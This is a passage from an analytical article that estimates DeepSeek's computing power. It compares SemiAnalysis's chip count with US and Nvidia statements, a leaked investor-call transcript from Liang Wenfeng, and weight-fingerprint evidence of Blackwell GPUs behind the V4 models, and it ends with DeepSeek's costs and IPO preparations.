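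Nvidia could still legally sell H20s to China when SemiAnalysis published its estimate, so only the H100s raise a legal problem. Of the 60,000 chips in the estimate, 50,000 could have been bought lawfully, but the 10,000 H100s must have been smuggled or obtained through some other breach of the rules. Renting H100s in a data centre outside China would not have been such a breach, but SemiAnalysis counts the H100s as part of DeepSeek's own servers.

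Smugglers could probably have supplied that many. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but his industry sources said it was under way by early 2024. That year journalists at The Information, a technology news site, interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, and Allen writes that each network showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $340 million at the price of lawful H800s, and presumably more from a smuggler, so a handful of such deals would have been enough.

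It is unclear whether DeepSeek obtained any H100s. Its silence about them is weak evidence that it had none, because admitting to them would mean admitting that somebody had broken US law. The design of its models is better evidence. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Allen cites, observed that many of V3's innovations are ways to get the most out of chips with slow links, and that this work would have been wasted on H100s. Allen takes this as a strong sign that DeepSeek had many H800s, though it could also have owned other chips. He also mentions Chinese news reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, but DeepSeek's later account of that training lists only H800s.

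### What Nvidia and US officials said in 2025

In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s it obtained after the ban. The official also said DeepSeek had used shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official did not say how many H100s DeepSeek had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies to try and evade*. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s, not H100s, Asia Times reports.

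Both had an interest in what they said, since the US government was defending its export controls and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China. Nvidia did have some first-hand knowledge of how DeepSeek trained its models. The internal documents that the House Select Committee on China obtained describe Nvidia staff helping DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s, and The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* dates the activities they describe to 2024. Nvidia's denial therefore carries some weight for V3, but much less for the rest of the fleet, because Nvidia would have no record of selling H100s to DeepSeek if smugglers had supplied them.

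The two statements can also both be true, if DeepSeek trained its published models on H800s and kept some H100s for other work. The official may have had intelligence that Nvidia lacked. But the official gave no number, so the allegation is as consistent with a few hundred H100s as with SemiAnalysis's 10,000.

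## What has later evidence shown about DeepSeek's computing power?

According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, Liang told investors in a closed online meeting that May that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" GPUs, most of which had arrived in the past month or two. Neither Nvidia nor US officials had given a figure for the company's whole fleet. Liang also said that DeepSeek's computing power had been fairly small in 2025 but was now expanding very aggressively, and that large batches of machines, nearly all Nvidia's, would follow in the coming months.

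SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper GPUs in January 2025, which have about the computing power of 24,500 H100s. Liang's 20,000 is close to that, but if most of them arrived in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had far less computing power before then than SemiAnalysis believed.

### Is the transcript reliable?

The transcript first circulated as a PDF on WeChat. Huxiu's *Record of Liang Wenfeng's Talk from a WeChat Group* (2026) reproduces it with a warning that names and numbers may be wrong, because speech-recognition software produced the transcript and an AI tidied it. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had not confirmed the document.

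Good evidence indicates that the meeting took place and that the text is broadly genuine. Institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the May meeting to China's National Business Daily and called the content authentic (Li and Wen, 2026). Tencent Technology, whose parent company invested about 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek, published remarks from a record it said it had obtained. Liang's reaction also supports the text's authenticity. DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his remarks, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026).

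None of this confirms a particular number, and the software clearly made mistakes. In one passage Liang plans models that use "156" or "255" billion parameters at a time, which an investor later repeats as 150 to 250 billion. The English translation by Momentum Works, a research firm, refers to a coding agent catching up to the "MILES/office level", probably a garbling of Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models.

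The 20,000 figure is more reliable than most because Liang gives it twice, and other remarks rule out a tenfold error. He said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which was more than DeepSeek could afford. A GB300 has roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so that is about 125,000 H100-equivalents. If DeepSeek had 200,000, it would already have had enough. The true figure can't be 2,000 either, because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

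Liang's remark that most of the chips had just arrived matters more for the dispute but is less well supported, since he makes it only once. His comment that DeepSeek had little computing power in 2025 supports it, though he may have meant little by American standards.

### Putting the two estimates in the same unit

Liang doesn't say which "H" he means, but he must have meant the H100, the H800 or the later H200, which all have about the same computing power. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's computing power, so 20,000 H20s would equal 3,000 H100s. If most of those were new, the older machines would have less computing power than the cluster that trained V3.

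Since most of the 20,000 H100-equivalents were new, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. That is at most about 40% of the 24,500 SemiAnalysis had estimated more than a year earlier. If three-quarters of the 20,000 were new, the older machines came to only 5,000. If Liang counted High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, they would make up 3,200 of the older total, leaving fewer than 6,800 for everything else.

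### Could both figures be right?

Many of the 30,000 H20s may never have been delivered, but they contribute so little computing power that removing all of them explains little of the discrepancy.

| Hoppers DeepSeek had in early 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's full estimate | 24,500 |
| The same without the H20s | 20,000 |
| The same without the H100s | 14,500 |
| Half of the full estimate, with High-Flyer using the rest | 12,250 |
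| Only the 10,000 H800s | 10,000 |
| Only the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 | 2,048 |
| **Limit implied by Liang's remarks** | **under 10,000** |

The conflict is over the 20,000 H800s and H100s. Even if DeepSeek never had any H100s or H20s, 10,000 H800s would still be slightly too many.

High-Flyer's share could explain more of the gap. SemiAnalysis counted machines that High-Flyer and DeepSeek used jointly, while Liang was talking to prospective investors in DeepSeek alone and may have left out whatever belonged to the fund. To explain the whole gap by itself, High-Flyer's share would have to be about 60% of the Hoppers, which seems like a lot for trading.

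Chip retirement can't explain much. Liang told the investors that Nvidia chips can be written off over five years. By that rule, the A100s, bought in 2021, were due to be retired in 2026, but an H800 bought in 2023 would have had two years left.

DeepSeek might also have rented GPUs in 2024 and later returned them, in which case SemiAnalysis could have counted them and Liang would not. However, Liang also said that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters, a remark that Li and Wen reproduce. He could have meant only the clusters it owns, but the remark does not support the idea of a large rented fleet.

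Liang may have had reasons to understate the number. He was asking for money to buy chips, and he liked to describe DeepSeek as keeping within a year or two of the Americans on a twentieth of their computing power. A small fleet would fit that description and attract less attention from US export officials. But he was speaking in private to investors who could ask to inspect the machines, and the host asked them not to pass on figures, particularly the number of cards. Liang also wasn't especially guarded about the law. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out his remark that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its larger rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

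SemiAnalysis may also have counted too many GPUs. Its estimate would need several corrections to fit under Liang's limit, and the H100s and H20s, which already had the least public evidence, are the easiest to doubt.

### The chips that served DeepSeek's users

DeepSeek had already given a glimpse of its fleet in early 2025, when it published figures for one day of running V3 and R1 for the public. At full list prices, the day's use would have brought in $562,027, a margin of 545% over the cost of the computing. Revenue was therefore 6.45 times cost, and at the $2 per GPU-hour DeepSeek used in its V3 report, the number of GPUs follows:

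$562,027 ÷ 6.45 = about $87,100 a day

$87,100 ÷ (24 hours × $2) = about 1,815 GPUs

The 1,815 GPUs were H800s, and that number is a daily average, so the peak was higher. The $562,027 was a notional figure, though ChinaTalk describes it as money the company earned. This error doesn't affect the GPU count, which depends only on the cost.

In the lowest estimate, DeepSeek could have served all its users from the cluster that trained V3, with a couple of hundred GPUs to spare on average. If it kept that cluster for research and served users from other machines, it had at least 3,900 H800s. Adding the A100s brings the group's minimum in early 2025 to between 5,200 and 7,100 H100-equivalents. Those totals are below Liang's limit of 10,000, so DeepSeek's earlier disclosures and the leaked transcript are consistent with each other.

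They don't rule out a much larger fleet, since DeepSeek could have been using tens of thousands of other GPUs for research. But the choice of chip is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate. H20s are well suited to serving users, and a company with 30,000 of them would have had little reason to use its scarcer H800s for that in the weeks when R1 was attracting so many users. The most likely explanation is that most of the H20s had not arrived, although DeepSeek could have been using them for something else.

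### Traces of Blackwell in the V4 models

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published by Will DePue on 12 November 2026, draws a different kind of evidence from the weights of models that anyone can download. Before training starts, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers generated on a GPU. The pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and faint traces of it survive training. DePue recovered the traces and searched for the combination of chip and settings that would reproduce them.

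DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026. The smaller, V4-Flash, matches the Blackwell B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. DeepSeek therefore seems to have used at least two kinds of Blackwell system. Both kinds need a US licence for export to China, and nobody has reported one.

The identification looks strong. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations, so chance alone could produce a match of about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation), but the best evidence for each of the six Chinese models he links to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. For V4-Flash, he also reproduced the match on a real Blackwell chip and ruled out the one alternative he knew of, specially configured AMD hardware. He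 considers that alternative very unlikely for V4-Pro.

The traces identify the type of chip that created the starting weights. They don't prove that the same type was used for training, though switching would be odd, and they don't show how many chips were used. DePue estimated the number of chips separately, from each model's size and training data, using the same six-operations rule that Epoch AI applied to V3. He assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed for two to three months for V4-Pro and six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

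| Model | Best estimate of GPUs | Range | H100-equivalents (best estimate × 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 2,500–3,750 |
| V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 5,000–6,250 |

The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The V4 numbers are still imprecise, because a run half as long would need twice as many GPUs. DeepSeek may also have trained both models on some of the same machines, so the two rows shouldn't be added together. Both rows cover only the final training runs.

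The dates help interpret Liang's count. A model released in April after two or three months of training must have been using its chips by about February, so they can't be among the machines that arrived in the month or two before 20 May. If DeepSeek owned the V4-Pro cluster, the cluster was part of the older fleet of fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents and, on DePue's best estimate, made up at least 5,000 of them. That leaves fewer than 5,000 for all the Hoppers and A100s, about a fifth of SemiAnalysis's Hopper total.

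But DeepSeek may not have owned the chips. DePue's method can't show where they were or how DeepSeek got access to them, and a Chinese company can rent Blackwells in another country. Liang might well have left rented machines out of his 20,000. If so, his figure understates what DeepSeek could use and is harder to compare with SemiAnalysis's estimate, which was of access rather than ownership.

DePue's work also doesn't settle whether DeepSeek's earlier fleet included H100s. V3 matches the Hopper generation, but H800s, H100s and H200s all leave the same traces, so the claim that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s still rests on statements by DeepSeek and Nvidia.

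### What DeepSeek spends now

Liang told the investors that annual revenue of $1 billion would roughly balance the company's cash flow, covering research and all other costs. He thought DeepSeek could bring in a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and, if demand grew further, would not be far from a net profit. His remarks suggest that DeepSeek cost between a few hundred million dollars and $1 billion a year to run.

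That can't include all the chips Liang wanted to buy. He said he would gladly spend the whole first funding round ($7.4 billion) on Nvidia cards within six months if he could find them at a reasonable price, but he didn't expect to. He said that spending even 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) in 2026 would be an outstanding result for the purchasing department. The obstacle was supply, and Huawei couldn't make up the shortfall. It had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 Blackwells.

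Unemployment Labs uses a price of about $70,000 per Blackwell, including the chip's share of installation costs. At that price, 20 billion yuan would buy around 42,000 of them, or roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents. A year of buying on that scale would therefore add about five times as much computing power as DeepSeek had in May.

The 2026 figures therefore can't be applied to 2024. DeepSeek had no outside investors then, its models were smaller, and it had not yet received most of the GPUs in Liang's count. If the fleet had only just expanded, the similarity between a running cost of up to $1 billion in 2026 and the $636 million a year implied by SemiAnalysis's table is a coincidence. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost $175 million a year. If Liang's account is accurate, DeepSeek's computing in 2024 probably cost less than that, unless it was renting much more computing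 power. Lambert's rough estimate of $500 million for a year at DeepSeek would then be too high as well, though still much closer than $5.6 million.

The remarks are a weaker test of SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate for the servers. Money already spent on machines doesn't appear in next year's cash costs, so a company could own $1.6 billion of servers and still cover its bills with $1 billion of revenue. The evidence against the estimate comes from the chip count.

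DeepSeek's later fundraising shows how much it can now spend but doesn't reveal its past spending. The company resumed its second round after the pause in July, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that it raised nearly twice its original target. Huxiu reported that by 22 November, 31 investors had put in about 100 billion yuan and Liang still held around 75% of the company.

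A stock listing would require DeepSeek to publish audited accounts, and the company has been preparing to list since at least July. That month, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Said to Be Preparing an IPO* reported that it aimed to finish its financial report by the end of December and apply in late 2026 or early 2027. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) named the bank and the exchange. JRJ's *Insiders Confirm DeepSeek Is Preparing for a STAR Market IPO* (2026) reported that CITIC had begun examining the company but had not signed the formal agreement to prepare it for listing. In late November the listing was still in preparation, and DeepSeek does not appear to have published any accounts. SemiAnalysis does not appear to have publicly replied to the transcript or revised its count, though it may have done so in the data it sells to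 subscribers.
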